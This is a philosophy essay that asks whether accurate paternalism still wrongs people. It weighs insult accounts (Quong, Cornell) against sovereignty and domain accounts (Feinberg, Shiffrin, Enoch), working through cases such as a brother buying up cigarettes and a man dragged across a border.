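# Whether accurate paternalism still wrongs people: sovereignty and trespass accounts against the insult view

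## The question and the two families of answer

Paternalism is interfering with a person, or taking over a decision that is theirs to make, for their own good and without their consent. The term comes up most often in arguments about law and medicine, where the standard examples are helmet laws for motorcyclists and doctors who keep a grim diagnosis from a patient, but it applies equally to how friends and relatives treat one another. Why the person should have any complaint is less obvious than it seems, because many of the usual complaints assume that the helper has made a mistake.

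Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, mentions someone who tries to make another person more frugal by disabling the pop-up advertisements on that person's computer, which feed compulsive spending. Suppose the helper is right that the advertisements drive the spending, that the spending is doing real damage, and that the owner of the computer, who has meant to block them for months, would never have done it. Some weeks later the owner has savings and finds out why. Many people in that position would be both grateful and annoyed. The gratitude is easy to explain. The question is what the annoyance is about, since neither the results nor the helper's reasoning was bad.

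The owner might object to the helper's opinion of them by saying, "So you think I can't run my own life." Or the owner might say, "That was mine to deal with," which would make sense even from someone who fully shared the helper's opinion. Philosophers have built a family of theories on each reply.

### What makes an act paternalistic

The usual starting point is Gerald Dworkin's definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On Dworkin's analysis, X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z when three conditions hold:

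- Z, or its omission, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X acts without Y's consent.
- X acts only because X believes that Z will make Y better off, or will otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

Dworkin has doubts about each condition. A father who distrusts one child's way with money might leave that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say how the father has interfered with the child's liberty or autonomy. "Without consent" is weaker than "against the person's will", since the person, like the owner of the computer, may know nothing about the matter. "Only because" may be too strict, because people and legislatures often act for several reasons. Dworkin would accept different versions of the definition for different purposes, such as one for doctors and patients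 and another for laws on unhealthy food.

The third condition concerns what X believes, and none of the three requires the belief to be true, so a meddler who is right is still a paternalist. The conditions also do not settle whether paternalism is wrong. Dworkin would rather look for a definition free of moral terms and accept a moral one only if that fails. Other writers build more into the definition. Jonathan Quong, as Begon (2016) reports in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, counts an act as paternalistic only if a negative judgment about the other person's ability to advance their own good motivates it, so the word itself already suggests an insult. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, agrees with those who say that no definition can settle whether paternalism is permissible. Whether disabling the advertisements was paternalistic is a separate question from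 whether it wronged the owner.

Whether the helper should have acted is a further question. A pro tanto wrong counts against an act and remains a wrong even when other reasons outweigh it, so a helper can wrong someone and still do the right thing on balance. An act is unjustified when the reasons against it outweigh the reasons for it. Dworkin's example is the benevolent lie. Any lie abuses the trust that assertion depends on, but a particular lie may be justified because it prevents something worse.

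Quong makes a claim of this sort about paternalistic laws. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, quotes him as saying that even a justified policy has the drawback of denigrating citizens' moral status. Quong calls such policies "prima facie" wrong, which strictly means only that they look wrong at first sight. Turner argues that he must mean pro tanto, because on his account the wrong remains even when the policy is worth having. Fox does hold the weaker position, that paternalism should always make us stop and think but sometimes gives us nothing to regret, as when someone locks away a despondent friend's brandy and firearms. The disagreement is easy to miss because both sides can approve of the same acts. Two people may agree that the helper did well to disable the advertisements, though only one of them thinks the owner is due an apology.

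### Insult, sovereignty and domain

According to the insult view, paternalism wrongs people because it rests on or expresses a demeaning judgment about their ability to run their own lives. Quong, its most discussed recent defender, argues that acting on such a judgment treats an adult as unable, at least for the moment, to rationally pursue their own good, and so denies their standing as a free and equal citizen. Nicolas Cornell argues that paternalism is insulting because the act conveys that the actor knows better, whatever the actor was thinking.

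Joel Feinberg's sovereignty view, set out in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), models the individual on an independent state. Each person has a right to decide what happens within a personal domain, which includes the body, privacy, property and at least major life decisions. Interfering for the person's benefit violates that right, much as a well-meant incursion violates a state's border. Feinberg distinguishes the right from the person's good and denies that the right exists only to serve that good.

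On the domain view, which is Seana Shiffrin's, the paternalist substitutes their own judgment or agency in matters that are legitimately another's to control.

Shiffrin calls paternalism both an intrusion and an insult, so the word "insult" does not by itself show which family a writer belongs to. A better guide is which of the two the writer uses to explain the other. Cholbi holds that paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their agency, and reads Cornell as treating the insult as more basic. The order matters a good deal when the helper is accurate. If the insult is fundamental, whatever removes it also removes the wrong, but if the intrusion is fundamental, the wrong could remain without the insult.

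### Three things a carer can be right about

"The carer was right" is ambiguous, because a carer (anyone who acts for another person's good) can be right about what is good for the person, how able the person is to secure it, or whether the person's present choice is voluntary.

The judgment about welfare is the simplest in the case of the computer, because the owner is better off solvent. But Dworkin points out in his encyclopedia entry that a person's good may include making their own decisions and having others respect them as an independent agent. If it does, interference itself does some harm to the person it helps, and a carer who is right about welfare must have counted that harm and found that the person is still better off overall.

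Judgments about ability vary in strength. Begon separates distrust of someone's judgment from distrust of their will. The owner of the computer may not see what the spending is doing, or may see it and click anyway. These judgments are also usually local. In Cholbi's illustration, one person may think herself better than another at financial decisions but no better at dietary ones, and she may be only competent with money while the other is a novice. The judgments can also be modest. Turner, drawing on Peter de Marneffe, observes that expecting someone to make an error doesn't imply that they lack an ability, since everybody makes errors.

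Voluntariness is a property of a particular choice. On Feinberg's account, as Begon summarises it, a choice is less voluntary to the extent that it comes from coercion, ignorance of relevant facts, a disturbed emotional state, mistaken reasoning or lack of thought. Feinberg insists that an adult can make a perfectly genuine choice that the rest of us find unreasonable. The distinction between soft and hard paternalism depends on whether a choice is voluntary enough. Soft paternalism allows interference only to prevent or check for choices that are not, while hard paternalism allows interference with informed and voluntary ones.

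A carer can be right on one of these points and wrong on another. Dworkin describes two men about to jump from a window. One believes he will float to the ground, and the other thinks it important to be spontaneous. Dworkin uses them to distinguish mistakes about facts from mistakes about values, but the example also shows that welfare and voluntariness are separate questions. The fall will hurt both men, so a bystander who thinks jumping is bad for them is right in both cases, but only the man who expects to float is ignorant of what he is about to do.

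A person can make a choice that is bad for them without lacking the ability to look after their own interests. In one of Feinberg's cases, someone knowingly gives up some of their own good for other people or for a cause. A carer may be right that this is bad for the person, but would be mistaken to conclude that the person cannot look after their own interests, because the person was not trying to.

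The insult view is about judgments of a person's ability. The right Feinberg defends protects voluntary choices, so for him it matters much more whether a choice was voluntary than whether it was wise. Helpers usually defend themselves by saying they were right about the person's welfare, but that is not the main question in either family of theories.

### The test

To find out which complaints depend on error, we can imagine that the carer does exactly what they did before, but that their judgments are true and supported by good evidence. An account is accuracy-insensitive if its answer to whether the act wrongs the person stays the same.

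Enoch (2016), in *What's Wrong with Paternalism*, asks what could be morally objectionable about a paternalist's belief if it is true and is the one the evidence best supports. Turner makes the same point against any attempt to derive the wrong of paternalism from a negative judgment alone. The stipulation has to include both truth and evidential support. Suppose a carer assumes that no woman can manage money and happens to be right about the woman in front of him. She has reason to resent his prejudice even though his belief about her is true. If he instead has excellent evidence but reaches a false conclusion, she has a different grievance, because his help may harm her.

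A carer can correctly judge a choice to be voluntary or not voluntary, and the two cases need separate treatment. If the carer correctly judges that the choice is not voluntary, even Feinberg may not object to some interference. In the more demanding case, the carer correctly judges that the choice is informed and voluntary but overrides it because it is bad for the chooser.

Holding the act fixed matters because changing what the helper knows would often change what the helper does. A helper who understood the computer's owner better might simply have talked to them. Even with the act fixed, other wrongs can confuse the result. Cholbi warns that most paternalistic acts also involve some other wrong, such as violence, deception, coercion or invasion of privacy, and that we may be reacting to those wrongs instead. If the helper guessed a password to get into the computer, the owner can object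 to that however accurate the helper was, and we can't yet conclude anything about paternalism from that objection. These wrongs are harder to separate from paternalism on Feinberg's account, because he counts privacy and property as parts of the personal domain. For him, entering the computer uninvited may be what makes the help a violation.

The limiting case is a guardian, a human or artificial carer whose judgments about a person's good are reliably correct. Most real carers are much less reliable, and one of the oldest arguments against paternalism depends on this.

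### Mill's argument from the outsider's error

*What is wrong with anti-paternalism?* (Sládeček 2024) examines three arguments against paternalism, which appeal to best judgment, autonomy and moral status. The classic source for the argument from best judgment is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Feinberg's sovereignty account is a version of the argument from autonomy, and the argument from moral status is Quong's.

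Mill says the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct is that, when the public does interfere, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". He argues that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can, and cares more about how their life goes. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even when true, are easily misapplied to particular cases by people who see those cases only from outside. Mill thinks the majority is more often right about rules for how people treat one another, because there it is judging its own interests. On personal conduct, public opinion is at best some people's opinion of what is good for others, and often only their distaste.

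All of this concerns probabilities, which the test sets aside. If this carer is right about this person, the observation that outsiders are usually wrong no longer counts against what the carer did. Dworkin's entry notes that a rule against all interventions may still be best if nobody can tell the good ones from the bad ones in advance and the bad ones do more harm overall. That would be a reason to forbid even the accurate carer from intervening, but it would not show that the person the carer helped was wronged.

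*On Liberty* also claims that constraint is itself harmful, even when outsiders are right about what is good for a person. Mill says that the errors a person is likely to commit against advice and warning matter much less than "the evil of allowing others to constrain him to what they deem his good". Feinberg accepts that forcibly replacing a person's judgment with an outsider's always does some harm, but replies that Mill could not show that this harm always outweighs the harm prevented. On Feinberg's reading, Mill mostly concedes this and allows exceptions, the best known being the person who would sell himself into slavery. If the evil of constraint is an evil for the person constrained, an accurate carer has already taken it into account.

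So Mill's arguments, taken as arguments about a person's good, give the computer's owner no complaint against a helper who was right. Feinberg thinks the owner may still have one, because a person's right does not give way to her good. Richard Arneson disputes this in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005). He takes Feinberg's charge to be that the paternalist wrongly subordinates the individual's right to her good, and he argues that the charge fails. If he is right, he says, we should return to something like Mill's broadly utilitarian liberalism, where the case against a helper rests on how the help affects people's lives.

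## The brother who buys up the cigarettes: wrong as demeaning judgment

Feinberg's complaint against an accurate helper depends on a right. The insult view offers a complaint that may not need one. A case from Fox shows why someone might want such a complaint. Angus has decided to quit smoking. His brother Malcolm knows that Angus has failed before, that he tends to give in when he sees his favourite brand, and that the first week is the worst. If Angus can last that week, his chances are much better. So Malcolm goes round all the local shops first thing every morning and buys every carton of the brand.

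Malcolm has spent his own money on goods that anybody may buy, and he has violated no right or liberty of Angus's. Fox thinks he may even have added to Angus's freedom, since Angus wants to be someone who doesn't smoke and the empty shelves help him become one. Yet Malcolm's shopping looks clearly paternalistic, and Angus could easily be cross about it. Fox worries most that Malcolm treats his brother like a child. He distrusts Angus's ability to carry out his own decision, and he bypasses Angus's reasoning when he could have talked to him.

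This case is one of the best for testing whether a complaint depends on error, because it involves no violence, theft or guessed password. Angus himself judges that he would be better off not smoking. Malcolm adds only a prediction about Angus's willpower, and we can suppose that the prediction is true and well supported by the earlier attempts.

### Quong's argument from moral status

Quong's definition of paternalism, which Fox quotes from *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), fits Malcolm closely. On this definition A acts paternalistically towards B when two conditions hold:

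- A tries to improve B's welfare, happiness, interests or values, or B's good in some other respect, in a particular decision or situation that B faces.
- A's motive is a negative judgment about B's ability to decide or cope well enough to advance that good, even supposing that B has the relevant information.

The supposition about information excludes ordinary warnings. Someone who tells Angus that his nicotine patches are out of date thinks he lacks a fact, but Malcolm thinks Angus has all the facts about cigarettes and will smoke anyway. Neither condition mentions liberty, and Turner points out that Quong leaves it out on purpose. Quong wants an objection that also covers policies such as subsidies, which add to people's options, so he doesn't base it on lost liberty or the value of autonomy.

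Turner reconstructs Quong's case against paternalism as an argument with three premises:

1. If A acts paternalistically towards B, A makes a negative judgment about B's rationality, willpower or management of emotion.
2. In making that judgment, A denies that B's moral status is equal to A's own (the comparative version), or diminishes B's moral status (the non-comparative version), or does both.
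3. It is wrong to deny that another person is one's moral equal, and wrong to diminish another person's moral status.
4. Therefore paternalism is presumptively wrong.

In the comparative version, Malcolm's fault is to treat himself as having better judgment or more willpower than Angus. In the non-comparative version, his fault is to treat an adult as unable, at least for now, to pursue his own good rationally, whatever Malcolm thinks of himself. If Malcolm had failed to quit as often as Angus, the first objection might not apply to him, but the second still would. Quong thinks most paternalistic acts are wrong in both ways.

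Quong needs the second premise because, without it, a critic could reply that paternalists' low opinions of other people's willpower are often correct. But if Malcolm's low opinion does commit him to denying people's moral equality, the critic must either accept Quong's objection or defend that denial, which hardly anyone wants to do.

### The accuracy objection

Enoch's question about true and well-supported beliefs applies to Malcolm. How can acting on such a belief wrong Angus merely because of its content? Turner calls this the epistemic justification objection, and notes that Sarah Conly, Jason Hanna and Enoch, among others, have pressed it. Even Daniel Groll, who thinks the negative judgment is what makes paternalism wrong when it is wrong, finds it mysterious how the judgment could do this.

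Part of the difficulty is about motives in general. Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* borrows an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Alfred wants to hasten his dying wife's death, so he buys what he thinks is poison but is actually the only cure for her illness. His intention reveals something terrible about him, but it surely doesn't make it impermissible to give her the cure. If a murderous motive doesn't settle whether an act is permissible, it would be odd if an accurate estimate of a brother's willpower did.

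The other part is about belief, and Enoch has examined it in the most detail. Evidentialism is the view that what someone ought to believe depends only on their evidence. If it is correct, the only question for Malcolm about Angus's record is what it supports. According to Fox's summary, Enoch concludes that other people don't owe us a good opinion and should judge us on the evidence they have.

A defender of the insult view could reject evidentialism. Some philosophers think that the practical stakes affect whether a belief is justified, a position known as pragmatic encroachment. The same glance at a label might justify a cook in believing that a sauce contains no nuts when he is eating alone, but not when a guest has a severe allergy. Perhaps the moral stakes of thinking badly of people raise the standard in a similar way. Enoch argues that this reply fails too. Turner (2023) notes in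 *On the expressive theory of paternalism* that Anne-Sofie Greisen Højlund disagrees. Højlund argues that because it is important to relate to one another as equals, paternalistic beliefs are objectionable unless the evidence for them is close to conclusive.

This dispute matters a good deal for ordinary meddlers, who rarely have conclusive evidence, but much less for accurate ones, whose evidence can meet a higher standard. If Angus has tried to quit fifteen times and given in within the first week each time, Malcolm meets Højlund's standard or comes close to it. The complaint against him would still hold only under a rule that forbids the belief however good the evidence is, and such a rule would require Malcolm to ignore what has happened fifteen times.

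### Enoch's alternative

Enoch locates the wrong of paternalism in the action, and his account works even if nothing is wrong with the belief behind it. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, explains this with a case that Enoch takes from Quong. A friend asks for a loan, and the lender is sure, and probably right, that the friend will spend the money in a way that leaves him worse off, perhaps on drugs. Believing this doesn't wrong the friend, but refusing the loan because of it may. The friend can fairly ask what business it is of the lender's, even if the prediction is correct.

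Enoch suggests that the friend's autonomy gives the lender an exclusionary reason, Joseph Raz's term for a reason not to act on some other reason. Raz's example is Ann, a banker who has to decide about an investment at the end of an exhausting day. Her exhaustion is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment's merits, though it doesn't make the investment any worse. Similarly, the friend's autonomy is a reason for the lender not to refuse on the ground that refusing would be good for the friend, but it doesn't make the drugs any less harmful.

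Ann's exhaustion counts against relying on her judgment because it makes that judgment unreliable. If she somehow knew that she had assessed the deal correctly, she could go ahead. But the friend's autonomy excludes the lender's reason even when the lender is right, so Enoch's account is accuracy-insensitive.

It also gives Angus a complaint without giving him a right to the cigarettes. If Malcolm had bought the same cartons to smoke himself, Angus would have been unlucky but would have had no complaint. On Enoch's account, the difference is Malcolm's reason for buying them. Anyone persuaded by the case of Alfred will be suspicious of this, because it means that buying the cigarettes can wrong Angus when Malcolm's reason is benevolent, even though it would not if his reason were selfish. Cornell admits that motives sometimes matter in this way. A discriminatory motive, for instance, can make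 an act count as discrimination, though he thinks it does so by changing what the act means.

Van Oosterum worries instead that exclusionary reasons fit badly with the common view, which Enoch shares, that paternalism is a pro tanto wrong that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify. An exclusionary reason defeats other reasons without outweighing them, and generally takes priority however strong they are. Van Oosterum would drop the exclusion and directly weigh the reasons for and against intervening. The two disagree about how anyone could justify buying the cartons, but neither needs to find a mistake in Malcolm's belief to explain what counts against buying them.

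Enoch keeps the complaint against accurate paternalism but no longer bases it on insult. Begon says the objection shifts from the paternalist's mistrust, which may be justified, to the failure to treat the other person's autonomy as a reason not to act on that mistrust. On this account, Angus can still object even if he agrees with everything Malcolm thinks about him.

### From a low opinion to a lower status

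Quong could reply that even if the low opinion is innocent in itself, the wrong lies in the denial of equal moral status that comes with it. Turner thinks this second premise, that a negative judgment about someone's powers denies their equal status, is false. The premise has to hold on an account of equal status that also makes denying it clearly objectionable, and Turner doubts that any account can do both. If equal status meant equal powers of reasoning and self-control, Malcolm's judgment would deny it, but nobody believes that moral equals must be equally good at resisting cigarettes. If it means that everybody equally deserves moral consideration whatever their personal qualities, denying it is a serious matter, but Malcolm hasn't denied it.

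Philosophers who base moral status on rationality usually follow John Rawls in treating rationality as a "range property". Anyone whose rational abilities fall within a certain wide range has full moral status. Angus's weakness at a shop counter leaves him well within that range.

Quong replies that even if people don't have equal abilities, regarding them as equals requires treating them as if they could make effective decisions about their own good. Turner answers that this would be a duty to keep up an obvious fiction. We sometimes have reason to act as if something untrue were true, but it is hard to see what the reason would be here. The reason can't be that treating Angus as having the abilities he actually has lowers his moral status, because his moral status never depended on those abilities. It might be that other people will think less of him if they see Malcolm treating him this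 way. That is a real danger, but it concerns what Turner calls social status, meaning how others regard us and how we come to regard ourselves.

The reply can be improved so that nobody has to pretend. Ian Carter's idea of opacity respect, which Turner discusses, is that respecting people can mean declining to look behind the exterior they present, and so not assessing their varying capacities at all. An official who has never enquired into a citizen's willpower isn't pretending that it is strong. Accuracy would be no defence here, since the fault would lie in making the assessment. But Carter thinks opacity respect applies most clearly to political institutions, and doesn't claim it is appropriate everywhere. It would be strange to expect it of a brother, who has watched the earlier attempts and could hardly help forming a view. Turner doubts that respect requires even the state to avoid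 such assessments.

Quong's phrase is "free and equal", so Malcolm's judgment might offend against Angus's status as free by failing to recognise him as capable of choice. Turner replies that nobody is perfectly rational, so recognising someone as capable of choice can only mean recognising an imperfect capacity. Malcolm can recognise that capacity in Angus while expecting it to fail this week.

The comparative version conflates two comparisons that Turner separates: who is better able to secure a particular good for a particular person, and who is better at running their own life. Malcolm has to make only the first. He thinks he is better placed than Angus to keep cigarettes away from Angus, but he can also think that Angus could do the same for him with whisky. If Malcolm also looks down on his brother, Angus has good reason to resent that, but a carer can be right about somebody's willpower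 without feeling contempt for them.

Turner suspects that Quong's underlying concern is social status. Quong challenges his critics to say that paternalistic policies are "no threat at all" to citizens' moral status, and a threat is something that might lower a person's standing. A negative judgment can't lower Angus's moral status, but gossip can lower his social status. If the shopkeepers work out why Malcolm comes in every morning, Angus may become a local joke. That would harm Angus, but if Malcolm is right about his brother's welfare, he has already taken this harm into account, so this version of the complaint gives Angus no separate grievance.

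Quong gives accuracy a limited role. He compares Steven Wall's example of a friend who offers someone $50 to visit a natural park with a state subsidy for such visits. Quong considers both presumptively wrong, but he thinks the friend's offer is more likely to be justifiable, because the friend presumably acts on detailed knowledge of the person, which shows a respect that partly makes up for the disrespect. By this standard, Malcolm's knowledge of exactly which brand and which week would help to justify what he did but would not remove the wrong. Turner thinks Quong has the comparison backwards. A seat-belt law rests on a judgment about some unidentified part of the population, so it singles out nobody, whereas Malcolm's purchases rest on a judgment about Angus. Quong and Turner may both be right, since detailed knowledge makes a helper less likely to blunder and also makes the low opinion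 more personal.

### True remarks that insult

It can be wrong to say something aloud even when there is nothing wrong with thinking it. If a stranger in the street announces that someone is badly dressed or overweight, that person can object to the remark without disputing its truth. Cornell, who gives this example, says that truth is a complete defence in libel law but not against a charge of insult. Respecting people sometimes requires looking past their failings, or at least not stating them in public. He says that nobody would tell the Queen of England she had a stain on her clothes, however obvious it was.

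Cornell's theory is the insult view's best answer to the accuracy objection, because the objection was directed at beliefs and motives and his theory relies on neither. He holds that an action is paternalistic when it provides some benefit to a person, though not necessarily a net benefit, and implicitly expresses the claim that the actor knows better than that person what will benefit them. He counts claims about the person's willpower as claims of this kind. A paternalistic action is wrong to the extent that what it expresses is insulting, and a true claim can be insulting.

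But not every true message of this sort is an insult. Cornell thinks that people who object to all of them lack humility, since everyone is often wrong about their own good. If his wife now and then makes him eat something healthier, he has no reason to be indignant, though he would if the customer at the next table tried it. For Cornell, the most important factor is how much superiority the action implies. "I have less of a sweet tooth than you" is a limited claim that friends and spouses can make while respecting each other, unlike a general claim to be the better judge of someone's life.

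The accuracy of the helper's judgment about this particular person hardly affects whether the help is objectionable. Cornell says that a person who did in fact know best may still have no reasonable objection to a mild intervention, because they might easily not have known. A helper can also be objectionably paternalistic towards someone who definitely lacks the capacity to choose, by assisting them in a condescending or stigmatising way. So the truth of a claim does not cancel the insult it expresses, but a setting in which the same claim carries no general disrespect can.

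Cornell tests the idea on two marriages. In the first, a woman spends too many fine summer days at the office, and her husband secretly rearranges her appointments, turns up unannounced and takes her sailing, refusing to take no for an answer. In the second, a woman admits that she works too much but can't change her habits, and her husband keeps nudging her to work less by hiding her work phone, rearranging her office and not passing on messages. Cornell finds the second husband worse, although he uses less force, because his behaviour as a whole implies that she can't choose well for herself. Malcolm's shopping is repeated and indirect, like the second husband's conduct, but it is also limited, like the first's, since it concerns one brand in one difficult week. On Cornell's theory it is probably a small insult, if it is one at all.

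Turner explains the marriages without mentioning insult. He thinks the second wife has lost more autonomy, which he measures by the force of an intervention, the number of choices it affects and the value of the options it removes. The sailing trip is forceful, but the first wife still decides how to organise her working life, while the second wife no longer does. By that measure Malcolm takes little autonomy from Angus, who can still buy another brand or go to a shop further away, and who has himself decided the missing option is not worth having.

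### The ranger's sign

Because Cornell cares about what an action expresses, he thinks people can be paternalistic by accident. A park ranger puts up a sign prohibiting climbing on some rocks because she wants to protect the delicate lichens there. The sign closes one of the area's more challenging ledges, where there have recently been accidents. The ranger never thought about the climbers, but a climber might plausibly object that the authorities are trying to protect people from their own decisions. Cornell thinks the climber would be right, and that the ranger has been unintentionally paternalistic, just as people are sometimes unintentionally insulting.

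Turner finds this implausible. He thinks it more natural to say that the climbers have made a reasonable mistake about the ranger's reasons. Adding the words "delicate lichens" to the sign would have removed the charge of paternalism, which suggests that at most she failed to communicate. He admits that people's intuitions about such examples vary too much to settle the matter, so he examines the theory's further implications.

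Turner's secret paternalism objection to Cornell's theory uses the case of a government with a long and sincere record of leaving people alone. Its legislators come to believe that citizens don't know what is good for them, and pass laws to discourage certain habits for the citizens' own sake. They hide this motive and offer other justifications, which everyone believes because of the government's record. No citizen could reasonably take the laws to mean that the government knows better, so the laws don't express that. Cornell's theory then implies that the laws are not paternalistic, that an insider who denounced them as paternalistic would be mistaken, and that the citizens could complain of deception but not of paternalism.

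In his public relations objection, a government that acts openly persuades its citizens over many years that governments show respect by looking after people's welfare. The citizens still criticise particular policies as incompetent or beyond the government's authority, but they no longer find it insulting to suggest that the state can do better for them than they can. The policies restrict the same choices for the same reasons as before. If the wrong of paternalism were an expressed insult, the campaign would have removed it.

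One reply is that the citizens' new attitude doesn't count, because manipulation produced it. Turner answers this by changing the example so that the attitude results from decades of open discussion in good faith. Another reply is that the citizens ought to feel insulted, whatever they actually feel. But then some feature of the policies, other than what they express, must give the citizens reason to feel insulted, and that feature is what makes the policies wrong. If the feature is that the government has taken over decisions that belong to the citizens, then explaining the wrong mainly requires an account of which decisions those are.

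A defender of Cornell could accept the public relations case. Words that were once insults lose their force when nobody uses or hears them that way, and it isn't obvious that actions are different. The case of secret paternalism is harder to accept. If the legislators' real reasons came out ten years later, the citizens would think they had discovered an old wrong. It would be odd to tell them that, apart from the deception, nobody had wronged them until the reasons came out.

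### Care that nobody notices

Suppose Angus finds the shelves empty, assumes the wholesaler has run out, and gets through his week. The shopkeepers think Malcolm is a very heavy smoker. Nobody has received a message about Angus's willpower or could reasonably have inferred one. On Cornell's theory, Malcolm has not insulted Angus or even been paternalistic.

Cornell might answer that the test is reasonable perception, and that someone who knew all the facts would see what Malcolm was doing. But then he couldn't call the ranger paternalistic, because someone who knew all the facts about her sign would know about the lichens and see no slight to the climbers. Neither standard makes both of them paternalistic. If the meaning of an action depends on what its actual audience can reasonably infer, the ranger is paternalistic and the undetected Malcolm isn't. If it depends on what a fully informed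 observer would see, the verdicts are reversed.

When Angus finds out, he will feel that Malcolm's shopping reveals a lot about what Malcolm thinks of him. Turner distinguishes two senses in which an action can express an attitude. In the "factive" sense, the action reveals an attitude the agent has, as slamming down a book reveals real anger. In the non-factive sense, the action expresses an attitude regardless of what the agent thinks, as flying a Confederate flag expresses an insult. Cornell's theory needs the non-factive sense, but Angus's anger fits the factive one, and Turner thinks this is generally true of people who resent paternalism. Their reaction amounts to asking "Is that how you think of me?!", and they would have little left to resent if they learned that it wasn't.

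It is therefore difficult to explain on the insult view how an accurate and discreet carer wrongs someone. In Cornell's sense, an act can be insulting even if what it expresses is true, but it needs an audience. An insult in the factive sense needs no audience, but it must reveal something objectionable, and a true, well-supported belief about Angus's first week is hard to object to. The computer owner, who learned only afterwards why the pop-up advertisements had stopped, is in the same position as Angus.

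The action may reveal more than a belief, though. Turner is disturbed that the husband who hides the phone treated his wife as "an object to be managed" when he could have talked to her or openly suggested some of his measures. No evidence about her working habits could make that attitude correct. Malcolm could also have spoken to Angus, and perhaps Angus would have given him the money and told him which shops to visit. If Malcolm never considered asking, Angus can resent that even if he accepts everything Malcolm believes about his willpower. But this complaint is about how Malcolm dealt with him, and it would not apply to every carer whose judgment is accurate. Turner doesn't regard it as the wrong of paternalism either, since he thinks that wrong concerns autonomy.

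### Fox on the missing special insult

Many of these theories try to explain Shiffrin's remark that paternalism conveys a special insult to autonomous agents. Fox thinks there is no special insult to explain. He relies on Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is a response to someone's excellence at something, such as Serena Williams's at tennis. Recognition respect is due to people because of their status, and Fox and Williams have the same status as moral agents. If Fox refused to admit that Williams is a great player, he would be mistaken and she could think him ignorant, but she would have no moral claim to a better opinion from him.

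Malcolm's low estimate of Angus's willpower is an appraisal, so it can't be the source of a moral complaint. In Fox's view, the complaint arises because we secure one another's standing as agents by drawing borders around the decisions that belong to each person. Someone who interferes inside those borders treats the other person as less than a full moral equal. That is insulting, but other wrongs insult people in the same way. A burglar who takes a television also disregards the owner's standing as someone with rights, though the owner probably notices the insult less because the theft is so much worse.

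Defenders of a special insult might say that paternalism is more serious because control over one's own good is the most important kind of control. Fox answers that a more severe insult is still the same kind of insult, and that we could find an equally severe non-paternalistic one. Defenders might instead say that paternalism involves a lack of both recognition respect and appraisal respect. But nobody has a moral claim to appraisal respect, so its absence may make the experience more unpleasant without adding to the insult.

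Fox thinks that concern for the other person distinguishes the paternalist and makes the insult milder. He criticises Quong for defining paternalism by a judgment, because a belief about someone's abilities doesn't move anybody to act without some further aim. An impartial utilitarian might interfere with people to increase total happiness, and might benefit Angus without caring about him. Malcolm, by contrast, acts for Angus's sake, and so acknowledges that Angus and his aims matter, even while failing to respect Angus's control over those aims. A burglar who gave the proceeds to the poor might have a partial excuse, but his kindness would be for someone else, so it would give his victim no reason to feel less insulted.

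Many people would say the opposite, that condescension is worse from someone who loves them. Fox attributes this reaction to a danger to the relationship. Angus may fear that pity has replaced respect and that he and Malcolm can no longer look each other in the eye. That fear can hurt more than a stranger's rudeness, even though the stranger shows less respect. The explanation is plausible for brothers who were close before, but it doesn't show that concern always softens the insult. Concern can also make a helper less willing to accept a refusal.

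Fox also gives well-meaning paternalists a partial excuse. Their concern is evidence of good character, and a duty of benevolence puts pressure on people to help before they can be certain that help is needed. A father who rushes to help a child who no longer needs it makes an understandable mistake. The pressure to act without certainty excuses helpers who get things wrong, so it matters less to Malcolm's defense if he is right about Angus. He can still say that he acted out of concern for Angus, and that this makes what he did less insulting.

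Fox is less clear about whether Malcolm wrongs Angus at all. Recognition respect doesn't depend on merit, so Angus keeps his claim to it even if Malcolm's belief about his willpower is true. This suggests that an accurate judgment can still be an insult. Fox also says that a justified intervention still carries the presumptive wrong of the insult. Yet he finds nothing to regret in locking away the despondent friend's brandy and firearms, and he describes paternalistic intrusions as impermissible "when mistaken". These remarks are consistent if the presumptive wrong is only prima facie, in which case Malcolm might not wrong Angus if his judgment is accurate.

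Whether Malcolm trespassed depends largely on which boundary he is supposed to have crossed. The cartons belonged to the shops and then to him, and Angus had no claim on anyone to keep the shelves stocked. If Malcolm intruded on anything, it was Angus's decision about how to quit. To show that he did, Fox would need to explain what makes that decision Angus's alone.

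## The man dragged across the border: Feinberg's personal sovereignty

Feinberg tests his account of which decisions belong to one person alone on a case with much rougher helpers than Malcolm. A man lives in a cruel police state. People who wish him well drag him, kicking and struggling, over the border into a liberal democracy. He may be resisting out of habit or family loyalty, or because he really prefers tyranny to freedom. Feinberg allows that the rescuers may be right when they tell the man that his new freedom is good for him in the long run. But he says they have still violated the man's autonomy, because forcing him into a condition he did not choose undermined his status as the person rightfully in control of his own life.

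People can violate someone's autonomy by making him freer, Feinberg explains, because autonomy is different from freedom of action. A person's freedom of action consists of his open options, and an option is open if nothing in his circumstances would stop him from taking it or force him to take it. The rescuers closed one option by force and opened many others, so the man now has more freedom than before. But they ignored his autonomy, which in Feinberg's sense is the right to decide.

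Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) gives a longer version of the argument, using medical examples to separate freedom from autonomy. If a man with claustrophobia agrees to hypnosis and conditioning, the treatment gives him new options, such as using lifts or working in a darkroom, without violating his autonomy. A therapist who cured him without his consent would give him the same options but would violate his autonomy. Someone with chronic suicidal depression may accept brain surgery that could leave him docile and unable to start any project of his own. Feinberg thinks that if the consent is fully voluntary, refusing him the operation for his own good would violate his autonomy, even though it would protect his freedom. Freedom is one good among others, and a person may trade it for contentment or anything else he values more. So when the rescuers say that the man dragged across the border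 will be freer, they are right about part of his welfare, but his complaint is about his autonomy.

### The person as a sovereign state

Feinberg uses "autonomy" to mean a person's sovereign authority over himself, like an independent state's authority over its territory. People also use the word for a person's capacity to govern himself, for how well he does it, and for an ideal of character. Feinberg contrasts sovereignty with the local autonomy that Britain might grant to Scotland, which is a privilege the central government can take back. A sovereign state governs itself by right and doesn't have to earn that right by governing well. If a man's well-wishers leave him alone only as long as he chooses sensibly, he has something closer to local autonomy.

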